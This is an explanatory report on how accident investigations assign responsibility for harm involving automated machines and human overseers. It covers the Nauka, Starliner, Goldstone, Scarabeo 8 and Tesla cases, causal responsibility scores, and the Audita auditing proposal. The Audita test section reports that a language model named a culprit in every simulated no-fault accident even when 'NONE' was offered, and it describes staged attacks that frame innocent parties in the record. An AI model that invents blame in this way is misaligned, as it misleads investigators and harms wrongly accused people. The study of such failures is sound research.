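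Kurs docked spacecraft automatically while people stood by to step in, but in the test the commander gave every command himself and nobody was in a position to oversee or correct him effectively. An investigator who asks only who was steering will find one culprit, while one who asks who was supposed to do each of the other tasks will be led to the people who designed the test. The commission's recommendations also suggest that the design was a problem, because they would restore what the test had taken away. Crews should have distance and speed data and an onboard simulator, the flight engineer should help the commander with manual dockings, and experimental dockings should take place only in contact with mission control.

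The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Tsibliyev had more control than the operators in the clearest examples, because he could brake the spacecraft or break off the approach, but he had much less than the phrase "beyond any doubt" implied.

The accident is a poor guide to accidents involving machines that make their own decisions. Tsibliyev steered the freighter by hand throughout, using TORU, so nobody had to ask why it had picked a particular path or whether its designers could have predicted it. In the invented accident, the free-flyer chooses its own path and the overseer is in another module. The collision also doesn't prove that automatic docking was safe. In August 1997, Mir's main computer failed while another Progress was docking, and the station lost control of its orientation.

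## How have investigations since 2021 divided responsibility?

Investigators have mostly held organisations responsible and have been fairly lenient with the people at the controls. The evidence comes from four cases: a Russian module that turned the ISS, an American capsule that lost control near it, a NASA antenna in California and a drilling rig in the Barents Sea. Officials published too little about the module for outsiders to tell who was responsible for what. Nothing published suggests that any of these machines had learned its behaviour from data, so the cases are better evidence about ordinary automation than about learning robots.

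### Nauka, July 2021

Nauka, a laboratory module with a mass of about 20 tonnes, docked automatically with the ISS on 29 July 2021. About three and a quarter hours later, its thrusters started firing and turned the whole station. According to *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* (2021), the module was lining itself up to fire its main engines, although it was already attached to the station. NASA first said the station had turned 45 degrees, but after further analysis it put the total at about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns.

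Nobody could switch off Nauka's thrusters because controllers hadn't yet set up a way to command the module through the station. They would have had to wait about 70 minutes for its next pass over Russia. Zebulon Scoville, a NASA flight director on duty that day, explained this on Twitter, according to *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). Meanwhile, controllers countered Nauka by firing thrusters on the station's Zvezda module and a docked Progress freighter. The station went 47 minutes without control of its orientation, so they had probably regained control before a command from Russia could have reached Nauka.

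The controllers had no causal power over the module, in the terms Sterz and colleagues use for an effective overseer. At first they also lacked knowledge, because nobody realised that Nauka was firing its thrusters until NASA noticed the station's orientation shifting.

Vladimir Solovyov gave the official explanation the next day. He blamed a "short-term software failure" that led the Nauka module to carry out a mistaken command to fire its engines and withdraw. Solovyov was flight director for the Russian part of the station and also chief designer at Energia, which built the module, so he was not a neutral judge of its software.

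Later that day Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, suggested that a "human factor" might have played a part, the same phrase President Yeltsin had used about the Mir collision. Daily Sabah (2021) quotes Rogozin as saying that "there was such euphoria" after the docking that "people relaxed". DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch* reports that he was talking about the seven people aboard. If so, the remark explains very little, because the crew could not have stopped Nauka however alert they were. If he meant controllers or programmers on the ground, he may have been right, but he didn't identify anyone in the quoted remarks.

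On 7 August, Rogozin said there had been "problems related to guidance system algorithms" and that it was hard to predict how the system would behave, according to TASS's *Nauka module docking incident caused by guidance algorithms*. The difference from Solovyov's account affects responsibility, because a software failure suggests that the program did something its designers never intended, while a problem with the algorithms suggests that it followed their instructions in a situation they hadn't thought through. In the second case, an investigator would look at who designed and tested the software, and at who left the thrusters able to fire after docking.

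Neither agency appears to have published a full report. Both were assembling teams of experts that August, according to Carreau's *NASA, Roscosmos To Assess Nauka Docking Incident*. IEEE Spectrum's *Nauka's Troubled Flight* called the fault "still-undefined" and asked whether hurried reprogramming during the module's flight to the station had contributed. It also noted that the public had heard much about the problems engineers overcame during that flight but very little about the thruster firing. The official explanations attributed the incident to software and an unspecified human factor, so they held no designer, manager or organisation responsible.

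### Starliner, June 2024

Nauka's misfire led NASA to postpone an uncrewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Three years later, fault-detection software shut off five thrusters on a Starliner carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams as it approached the ISS, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), which reproduces the investigators' main findings. The capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement and rotation, and it couldn't dock because it could no longer move forwards.

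According to New Space Economy, the crew flew by hand while teams on the ground test-fired the thrusters one at a time, recovering four of the five, and the capsule docked. The investigators approved of the decision to continue. Backing off for another attempt or going straight home could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also praised the crew and controllers and said they had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. People had to work out during the approach that stopping or retreating wasn't the safe choice.

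#### What the investigators found

The investigators concluded that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shut-offs. This clears the astronauts of causing the problem by taking the controls, whereas Russian officials were unwilling to clear Mir's commander in 1997. The word "specifically" still allows that manual piloting may have contributed in the same way as automated flight. The probable causes included the mechanical demand that the guidance system's firing requests placed on the thrusters, which have to fire whether the crew or the computer is steering.

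The other probable causes were also in the propulsion system. Some of the oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, had turned to vapour, and Teflon parts had deformed and restricted the flow through the valves. None of this suggests that the shut-off software malfunctioned. Switching off one bad thruster is sensible, but switching off five can leave a capsule unable to steer, and somebody should have analysed that possibility before the flight. The inquiry's lessons include better analysis of hazards and fault tolerance, and more frequent telemetry readings to make such faults easier to detect and diagnose.

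The technical root cause was still unknown when NASA released the findings in February 2026, as Aerospace America reported. The investigators did identify three organisational root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it without enough knowledge of the capsule.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which engineers had qualified them.
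- NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful suppliers, which led it to accept greater risk.

Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA still accepted the risk for a crewed flight. Isaacman said the earlier investigations had often stopped before finding even the direct cause, or had accepted a fault as unexplained.

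The team relied on 66 interviews for its organisational findings, with people from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. A bitter dispute can bias interviews about it, but the schedule is firmer evidence of pressure. The programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch.

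The team also found that NASA's commercial crew programme, its station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide. People attended every management meeting in case the decision on how the crew would get home was made there.

The crew came home on another company's capsule, and Starliner returned empty. One of its thrusters failed during the descent, leaving a single backup for that direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing the backup too "would have resulted in a loss of crew", so bringing the capsule back empty looks like the right decision. The Space Review reported at the time that the software for turning off malfunctioning thrusters had been disabled for the return. An investigator comparing the approach with the descent would need to know that the capsule had different automatic protections during each.

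#### The Type A class

NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap because the capsule had lost manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage was large, although nobody was hurt. The category also covers a spacecraft's unexpected departure from controlled flight, even if the crew soon recover control.

The investigators recommended the classification partly to get the flight into NASA's mishap database, where engineers on other programmes could learn from it. NASA accepted the recommendation about 20 months after the event.

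The findings extended to NASA's senior leadership as well as Boeing and the commercial crew programme. Isaacman told staff that "a considerable portion of the responsibility and accountability rests here" and that the leadership failures went "right up to the administrator of NASA". Bill Nelson was administrator at the time of the flight, so Isaacman was criticising decisions made under his predecessor. Isaacman continued to defend the goal of having more than one way to take crews to orbit. That goal is reasonable, but it is close to the one that investigators said had led managers to accept too much risk.

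### The Goldstone antenna, September 2025

Goldstone, in the Californian desert, is one of three sites from which NASA communicates with distant spacecraft. Its largest antenna is 70 metres wide. Cables and hoses connect the antenna to its base, so turning too far strains them. On 15 September 2025, an electrical fault made the control system misreport how far the antenna had rotated, and nobody noticed. The next day, the antenna repeatedly stopped at its limits while tracking the Juno probe.

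The operators could have left the antenna stopped, but they tried to find the cause, and some of their troubleshooting steps unintentionally bypassed software and hardware safeguards. The antenna then turned too far, damaging water lines and flooding the building. When the operators saw the water, they tried to park the antenna, which was the safe action as far as they knew. Because it had already passed its limits, this drove it further in the wrong direction and caused more damage.

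A hydraulic system that should have been the last mechanical safeguard didn't work. An earlier, undocumented incident had damaged it, and nobody had tested it adequately for some time. *NASA's Most Powerful Antenna Is Offline After a Preventable Accident* (Seeley, 2026) lists 11 hoses, at least 85 of 114 cables and all 56 structural connecting rods for replacement. NASA estimates the cost at $4.1 million to $4.6 million, enough to classify the accident as a Type A mishap although nobody was injured.

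NASA's investigation board attributed the accident mainly to software weaknesses, human error and the undetected failure of the hydraulic system (NASA, 2026). The board also criticised inadequate procedures, gaps in the control logic and a habit of relying on unwritten knowledge. It found that the workplace culture pressured operators to work as fast as possible, often beyond their usual roles and training, to keep the antenna running.

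News headlines simplified this in different ways. The headline *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network* (Rabie, 2026) gives one of the three main causes, although the article covers all three and begins with the operators' workload. The headline *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures* (Foust, 2026) directs attention to the organisation but omits the software and the broken safeguard.

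The term "human error" is accurate, because operators who don't know why a machine keeps stopping should be very careful about what they switch off or work around. But it could equally describe whoever failed to record the earlier damage, and most readers will probably think of the operators. The attempt to park the antenna is much easier to excuse, because the operators were responding to a flood and were mistaken about the antenna's position.

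The board placed the cultural problem at Goldstone, saying that staff at the network's other sites follow their assigned roles more consistently. One could object that the pressure came from above. Rabie cites a 2023 report by NASA's inspector general, which found that demand for the network's antennas sometimes exceeds supply by 40%. The comparison with the other sites is a fair reply, since they belong to the same overloaded network, but it doesn't explain how a final safeguard could go without adequate testing and without anyone higher up noticing. NASA is changing procedures and training at all three sites, so it evidently doesn't regard the problem as purely local.

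### The Scarabeo 8 rig, July 2024

An accident on an offshore rig is the closest of the four to the invented accident with the free-flyer, but the rig's machine had no autonomy and a person commanded it throughout. *Saipem Scarabeo 8 investigation of incident with personal injury*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, summarises the case in English. Saipem owns and runs the rig.

On 5 July 2024, a driller in a cabin was using one joystick to control both a catwalk machine, which carries heavy equipment on to the drill floor, and a manipulator arm. He used a screen to choose between them. He thought he had switched to the arm, but the joystick still controlled the catwalk machine. When he tried to pull the arm back, the catwalk machine moved forwards and pinned a colleague by the thighs against heavy pipe-handling equipment.

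All three men in the team had been watching the arm. The winch operator saw what was happening first and shouted over the radio, and the driller stopped and reversed the machine within seconds. The winch operator couldn't have stopped it himself, because the emergency stop was on the other side of the machine, out of reach from the drill floor. The injured man suffered crush injuries and took some sick leave. Havtil concluded that he could have lost both legs or died in slightly different circumstances.

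Havtil's direct cause is simply that the machine trapped the man. Its account of the underlying causes is far more informative:

- The driller could change machines without having to confirm the choice.
- When he looked at the drill floor, as he was supposed to, the screen showing his choice was partly outside his field of view.
- The machines had no lights or sounds to show which one was active.
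- Drillers had picked the wrong machine from time to time before, and nobody had analysed those mistakes or modified the system.
- The team was doing a job that its procedure didn't cover, without a risk assessment, and the injured man stayed in a danger zone while equipment was about to move.

A wireless remote control might have prevented the mix-up by letting a second person operate the arm. The remote had been out of order for about a year, and workers had asked for it several times. Havtil reports disagreement about whether using it would have introduced other risks. Schedule pressure is a less convincing explanation here than in the Starliner and Goldstone cases, because the urgent work was elsewhere on the rig and this job had no performance target.

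Havtil found four breaches of the regulations and addressed all of them to Saipem. One was that the design of the catwalk machine and its emergency stop did too little to prevent human mistakes. Havtil also criticised Saipem's checks on its own work. The company aimed to verify 20% of its work permits but verified only 11% in June, and the checks didn't cover routine jobs that needed no permit.

Saipem also ran its own investigation, led by the assistant manager of the same rig. Havtil considered the report thorough but called the double role unfortunate because it might have influenced some of the conclusions. Under NASA's scheme, the injury would probably have been only a Type C mishap, but Havtil sent a team offshore three days later and interviewed ten people, including the injured man.

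An older American case shows how much the order of the findings can matter. In December 2017, a catwalk machine on a drillship in the Gulf of Mexico killed a worker by pinning him against a post, in a gap of about three inches. *Investigation of December 2, 2017 Fatality* (2019), by the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, begins its list of causes with the victim, who "was in a hazardous location" and facing away from the machine. Further down, the investigators say that nobody had officially identified the gap as a hazard and that the written procedure was out of date. The ship had an anti-collision system, but it was meant to stop machines from hitting one another. Both reports cover individual behaviour and organisational faults, but a hurried reader of the American one could easily blame the worker.

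### How far the findings went

| Case | What the public received | Who investigated | Who the findings reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauka | Short statements | The space agencies; the builder's chief designer gave the first explanation | Nobody identifiable |
| Starliner | A report of about 310 pages, with redactions | A team that NASA appointed | Boeing and NASA's leadership |
| Goldstone | A redacted report | A board that NASA appointed | Operators and the site's working culture |
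| Scarabeo 8 | A detailed report, without the interviewees' names | An outside regulator | The company running the rig |

Publication seems to matter most. Without a published report, nobody outside the agencies can check whether Nauka's "human factor" was a programmer, a controller or just a remark on the radio. The Starliner report is heavily redacted in its technical sections, where an engineer would most want detail, but far less so in its management sections. Outsiders can therefore judge its organisational findings better than its explanation of the thrusters.

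Formal independence is a weaker guide to how far up an inquiry will assign responsibility. Havtil was the most independent of the investigators, yet it cited only Saipem for breaches, and not Aker BP, which had hired the rig, or the maker of the joystick system. This is partly because Havtil's job was to find breaches of the regulations, whereas NASA's Starliner team set out to examine organisation and culture as well as hardware. That team assigned responsibility higher up, despite working for the agency it criticised. Its report also came out under a new administrator, who had less to lose from it than his predecessor would have had. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered more.

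A finding about leadership or culture can also be harder to act on. Many people contribute to a culture that accepts too much risk, often over many years, and each of them can agree with the criticism without having to do anything specific. Havtil gave Saipem until 21 February 2025 to explain how it would correct the four breaches. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" for Starliner, but when reporters asked what that meant in practice, he talked about what had gone wrong during the flight and announced no personnel changes.

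## Can degrees of responsibility be calculated?

Degrees of responsibility can be calculated, provided investigators already know what would have happened if each person or machine had acted differently. Each party then gets a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the harm came to depending on what that party did. The number isn't a share of the fault, and it doesn't measure how badly anyone behaved.

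### Where the ordinary test fails

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, by which an act caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. NASA's check that a cause was necessary is in effect the same test. It works for most accidents, but it fails when two acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two ground controllers separately order the free-flyer in the invented accident to ignore its speed limit, and either order alone would have made it crush the man's hand. If one order hadn't been given, the other would still have led to the injury, so by the but-for test neither order caused it.

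The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same result. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy obviously broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a repair in 2001. They describe an event with variables, such as "Suzy throws" and "Billy's rock hits", and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. They then apply the but-for test under altered circumstances, for instance by supposing that Billy hadn't thrown. This freedom sometimes produced the wrong causes. If one man loaded a gun that nobody fired, and a prisoner died from a shot by somebody else, the original definition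 counted the loading as a cause of the death. A 2005 revision dealt with that case, but other counterexamples followed, and Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. In plain words, a group of acts caused a harm if:

- the acts and the harm both happened
- the harm would have disappeared if the acts had been different, with some other facts held exactly as they really were if necessary
- no smaller part of the group passes the same test.

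If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw saves the bottle, so her throw was a cause. No fact we could hold fixed would make removing Billy's throw save the bottle. In the case of the two controllers, only removing both orders saves the man's hand, so the orders together are the cause and each is part of it.

Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any such definition is right, and says the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the 2005 definition with a related legal test, the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each controller's order meets this test, because either one was sufficient given the rest of the situation.

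### From causes to numbers

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no definition into a scale. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six people who voted for the winner could have changed the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any single vote could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In general, the degree is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive.

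Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a preprint from Duke University, adapt the idea to Halpern's stricter definition. Audita is a proposed system for auditing accidents that involve several robots, AI agents and people. Its score is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of variables one has to change to make the harm disappear and $|W|$ is the number one has to hold fixed while doing so. Someone who did several things gets the highest score that any of them earns, so nobody can lower a score by splitting one command into three.

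In the first example, the robot's map lacks the equipment case, and the absent overseer would have stopped the robot in time if she had stayed. Either correcting the map or stopping the robot would have saved the man's hand. The second example compares the two reckless orders. In the third, the radio link drops one dangerous order, and someone else's later order causes the injury.

| Variant of the invented accident | Calculation | Scores | Total |
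|---|---|---|---|
| Stale map and missed stop, both needed | 1/(1 + 0) for each | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Two orders, either enough alone | 1/(2 + 0) for each | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| One order lost, a later one effective | Lost order is no cause; 1/(1 + 0) for the other | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The scores aren't shares of a whole, so they needn't add up to 1. If the injury also required somebody to call the overseer away and the man to be working beside the case, those two would score 1 each as well, and the total would be 4.

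The scores can also move sharply on small facts. If an attentive overseer would have been half a second too late, for example, the missed stop falls from 1 to 0. And each reckless controller scores 1/2 only because a colleague was reckless too. Had the colleague behaved properly, the score would be 1 for exactly the same order. In Du and Chen's own version of this case, a dispatcher that faithfully relays both orders scores 1, twice as much as either planner that issued them. (Audita labels the dispatcher a "conduit" so that readers don't mistake it for the culprit.)

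The score also depends on the choice of variables. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a score of 1/2 in a simple model of the rock-throwing and 1 in a more detailed one. If they then rule out the supposition that Billy's accurate throw misses, her score returns to 1/2. An investigator who reports such a score should therefore publish the model used to calculate it.

Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew with a separate "degree of blame". This is the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they all thought the bullet equally likely to be in any rifle. If the ground operator who started the robot thought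 there was a 2% chance that her command would injure someone, her degree of responsibility is 1 and her degree of blame is 0.02. If she should have checked and would then have put the chance at 30%, a lawyer would argue for 0.3. The definition deliberately leaves out her intentions and the alternatives she had, so it covers much less than moral blame does.

People's judgements follow the scale to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either the simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far off each player's count was.

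### How Audita would work

Audita combines the score with a record that is hard to falsify. Each command includes its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages that prompted it and a statement of its intended effect. The system rejects a command that cites no earlier message, and it logs every delivery. At regular intervals it computes a short code from all the messages and links that code to the previous one. The supplier, operator, insurer and regulator can all hold the same code, so a later alteration or deletion would show.

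After an accident, someone states the harm as a precise condition, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita traces the messages that led to it and discards any command that never took effect. It scores the rest, then reruns the events without each supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a preset margin. If messages are missing, it gives a range. If someone deleted one of the two reckless orders, the other controller's score would become "between 1/2 and 1", and Audita would note whose message was missing.

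The final report keeps four findings apart for each party:

- *Duty:* which rules applied to them.
- *Breach:* which of those rules they broke.
- *Causation:* their score.
- *Harm:* what happened and how serious it was.

Du and Chen treat a party as culpable only if it broke a rule and also helped to cause the harm. In the invented accident, the ground operator's command to start was necessary for the injury, so she scores 1, but she isn't culpable if she followed the procedure. A controller whose dangerous order got lost isn't culpable either, because that controller broke a rule but scores 0. Ordinary accident reports can also draw these distinctions, which are lost in a headline that names one culprit.

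The separation matters because a dishonest party can raise somebody else's score. A saboteur could choose to send a harmful command only if an innocent colleague sends a harmless one first, which makes the colleague's message a cause of the accident. Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The attacks raised the innocent party's score to 1 every time, but Audita never identified that party as culpable.

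### How well it did in tests

Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated accidents in a facility with several robots, and on teams of language-model agents that worked on maths problems and sometimes got them wrong. The error in the table is the total difference between the scores a method produced and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Error, simulated robot accidents | Error, maths teams |
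|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| Audita without its findings on duty | 0.367 | 0.408 |
| Language model asked who was at fault | 0.303 to 0.343 | 0.589 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.433 | 0.408 |
| Shapley values (average contribution across all combinations of parties) | 0.452 | 0.223 |
| Detector of unusual messages | 0.900 | Not tested |

The perfect result shows that the software does what its designers intended. It can't show that the definition of responsibility is a good one, because the separate program that worked out the correct scores used the same definition and the same rules about duty. A language model that named a single culprit was also bound to lose points whenever the correct answer was 1/2 and 1/2.

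A test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more persuasive. Audita assigned no blame, while the language model named a culprit in every run, even though its instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator who gives a chatbot a log and asks who was responsible should therefore expect a name, even if no one was at fault.

The maths teams' failures are also relevant to overseers. In 138 of 145, one agent made the mistake and another, whose duty was to combine the answers properly, let it through. (Du and Chen give the proportion as 95–98% across three sets of failures, but their count for one set, 43 of 47, is 91%.) A method that assigns blame to only one agent would miss the other's part in these failures.

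Audita's advantage largely disappears when nobody can rerun the events. On 184 recorded failures from an existing benchmark, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while three methods that asked a language model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. Shapley values also beat the full version on the maths problems when the agents ran on the smallest model.

#### What the real accidents show

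Every test was a simulation. To make the simulated accidents realistic, Du and Chen compiled what they call 42 public robot-accident records. Most are American workplace reports, but the records also include Layne's analysis of 41 deaths and some published classifications of accident patterns, so they don't represent 42 separate accidents.

| Pattern | Entries |
|---|---|
| A single wrong command | 11 |
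| A missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor | 11 |
| Unexpected start-up during maintenance | 7 |
| Blocked commands and defeated protections | 6 |
| Several failures, all needed | 6 |
| An error passed down a chain | 1 |

No accident in the collection has two causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Du and Chen acknowledge this and took the pattern from legal and philosophical writing. Yet this pattern produces the score of 1/2 and is the main reason for having a scale. If station accidents resemble those in the collection, nearly every score will be 0 or 1, and the calculation will add little to the but-for test. Investigators would then distinguish between people mainly by the findings on duty.

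Those findings depend on who wrote the rules. When Du and Chen kept the facts of their incidents the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of them. If a station's procedures require the overseer to stay with the robot but set no duties for whoever draws up her schedule, Audita could find only her in breach. That would make her a moral crumple zone, with a signed record and a precise number to support the finding.

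### Would its assumptions hold on a station?

Audita's guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key.

Some software can be replayed exactly, but Du and Chen found that even running two replays at once on one server could alter the result. Where exact replay isn't possible, Audita repeats the run many times and reports a statistical result. A robot drifting through a cabin can be replayed only in a simulator, and a person can't be replayed at all. When a supervisor in the simulated accidents fails to order a stop, Audita inserts the stop that a rule-following program would have ordered from the same sensor readings. But a program reacts much faster than a person, so the replay could indicate that the overseer's presence would have saved the man's hand when no real astronaut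 would have been fast enough.

The assumption of complete recording would fail on a crewed station, because astronauts talk, point and move each other's equipment. Du and Chen acknowledge that Audita can't detect influence through shared surroundings or through instructions given outside the channel. When they moved 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the record, Audita missed an average of 0.157 of responsibility. It didn't give anyone too high a score in 1,200 such runs, which is some reassurance that it won't overstate what a person caused, but it can still miss evidence that excuses them. In the invented accident, one person strapped a case to the wall and another called the overseer away. If neither sent a message, both score 0 on the recorded evidence, and the record shows the overseer's absence without the order that explains it.

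Recording every conversation in the cabin would reduce this problem, but the people who live there would lose much of their privacy. Messages would still not include a list of what prompted them.

**Safe keys** are the easiest of the three. In a crew of seven, keys are more likely to be shared than stolen. If an astronaut uses a tablet on which a colleague is still logged in to confirm that she is watching the robot, the record will show the colleague's signature. Requiring a fingerprint or a short personal code for each confirmation would mostly solve this.

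A station could still use the record without the scores. Signed commands would prove who ordered what. They would also protect against deliberate editing, unlike the simple checksums in the draft standard for an ethical black box. Each message takes 393 bytes, so storage would hardly be a concern. Calculating the scores is slow when there are many candidate causes, since each additional one roughly doubles the time. Fourteen candidates took about a minute. At that rate, 20 would take a little over an hour, which is acceptable for an inquiry, but 30 would take about 47 days.

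### Why a jury's percentages are different

Courts often express fault as percentages that add up to 100, because they have to divide damages between the parties. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent example involving an automated machine and a human overseer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

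In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the car news site Electrek. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. If it divided fault only between Tesla and the driver, the driver's share was 67%.

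No calculation of causal dependence would produce those figures. If the crash required both a driver who wasn't looking and a car that failed to stop, each scores 1. The jury had to judge how seriously each party had failed, which the score doesn't measure. Dividing each score by the total to get percentages gives odd results. The stale map and the missed stop in the invented accident would get 50% each. If investigators then added the person who called the overseer away, all three would get 33%, although nobody's conduct had changed.

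Tesla has appealed, and in November 2026 the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The company argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

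On Halpern's definition, recklessness and a defect can both be causes, so proving that the driver was reckless doesn't rule out the defect. Showing that the crash would have happened without the alleged defect wouldn't be enough either. If the recklessness and the defect would each have caused the crash alone, Tesla's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2, the same as each of the reckless controllers'. To reduce it to 0, Tesla would have to show that neither the defect nor anything misleading it had told the driver helped cause the crash. It would then be hard to justify assigning Tesla 33% of the fault.

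Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the award against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court used the $43 million figure for compensation, the limit would be about $129 million. This limit would reduce what Tesla pays but wouldn't change its 33% share of the fault.

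## Who is legally liable for harm done by a station's machine?

The country that launched a machine may be liable to another country, and the companies that built or ran it may be liable to the person it hurt. For an injury inside a station, the claim against a company is usually more useful, because the space treaties do not cover many of the people who work on stations and the ISS partners have given up most claims against one another. An injured astronaut keeps the right to claim for his own injury, but he needs a national law that supports the claim and a court that will hear it.

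### What the space treaties cover

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space, deals with these questions in three articles:

- Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its "authorization and continuing supervision".
- Article VII makes a country liable for damage that a space object does to another country or its people. It applies to any country that launched the object, procured the launch or provided the launch site.
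- Article VIII gives the country that registers an object jurisdiction and control over it, and over its personnel, while they are in space.

*Whose Fault Is It?* (2020), a paper on AI and space law, distinguishes responsibility, which arises from an unlawful act, from liability, which can follow from a lawful one. A country can therefore owe compensation for damage caused by a launch that broke no rule.

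The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the Liability Convention, sets two standards. A launching country is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant needs to prove only that the object caused the damage. If the object damages another country's object in space or hurts people aboard it, the launching country is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. For example, if a station's robotic arm drops a tool that survives re-entry and goes through a roof in another country, the launching country pays even if nobody was careless. The claimant would have to prove fault if the tool punctured another country's capsule instead.

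The convention doesn't cover harm to the launching country's own nationals, or to foreigners while they are "participating in the operation of that space object". These two groups make up most of a station's crew.

The process is also slow. Only a country can make a claim, normally within a year of the damage and through diplomatic channels. If a year of negotiations doesn't settle the claim, either country can ask for a three-member commission, which may take months to form and another year to decide. An injured person could therefore wait more than three years for a decision, which is only a recommendation unless both countries have agreed to be bound by it.

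According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, a country has formally invoked the convention only once, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada with radioactive material aboard. That damage was on the ground, so the case doesn't help establish what counts as fault in space.

### Fault without a person at the controls

The convention doesn't define fault, and the International Institute of Space Law's *Space Liability* notes that the criteria for judging its degree are still unsettled. If a person was at the controls, a commission could at least compare their actions with what a careful pilot would have done, but when a robot plans its own path, there is no pilot whose actions can be judged this way. *Space AI* (2025) adds that the treaties don't explain how to judge fault when an accident results from a model's error, conditions unlike those in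 its training, or behaviour that nobody designed.

Article III of the convention refers to the fault of a country or of "persons", so the robot can't be at fault, and a claimant has to connect its act to a country or a person. There are several ways to do this, and they give different answers for the original invented accident and for the variant in which the free-flyer learned to swing its load wide around corners.

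| Reading of "fault" | Case missing from the map | Learned wide turn |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody was careless in designing, approving or running the robot | Easy to argue, since nobody told the ground that the overseer had left | Hard to argue if the supplier tested the robot thoroughly |
| Somebody ignored an accepted standard or best practice | Depends on whether a standard for cabin robots exists | The same |
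| The country failed to supervise the activity, as Article VI requires | Possible, if it never asked how the map stayed up to date | Stronger, if it let a heavy robot change its own flying without review |
| The robot did something a careful person wouldn't have done | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The first reading is closest to the convention's wording. Kerr's *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)* examines whether ignoring best practice could count towards fault in a collision. That would give a commission a concrete standard for judging conduct, though best practice for satellites offers little guidance on robots near people's hands. The last reading is the most favourable to victims, but it would nearly abolish the fault requirement, even though the countries that drafted the convention chose absolute liability only for damage on the ground or to aircraft.

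Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that attempts to prove fault in orbit fail for a legal reason and a technical one, which is that nobody watches space closely enough. The technical objection is much weaker inside a station, where cameras and logs may show the whole accident. The hard part there is deciding which human decision, if any, fell below a reasonable standard.

### The ISS agreement

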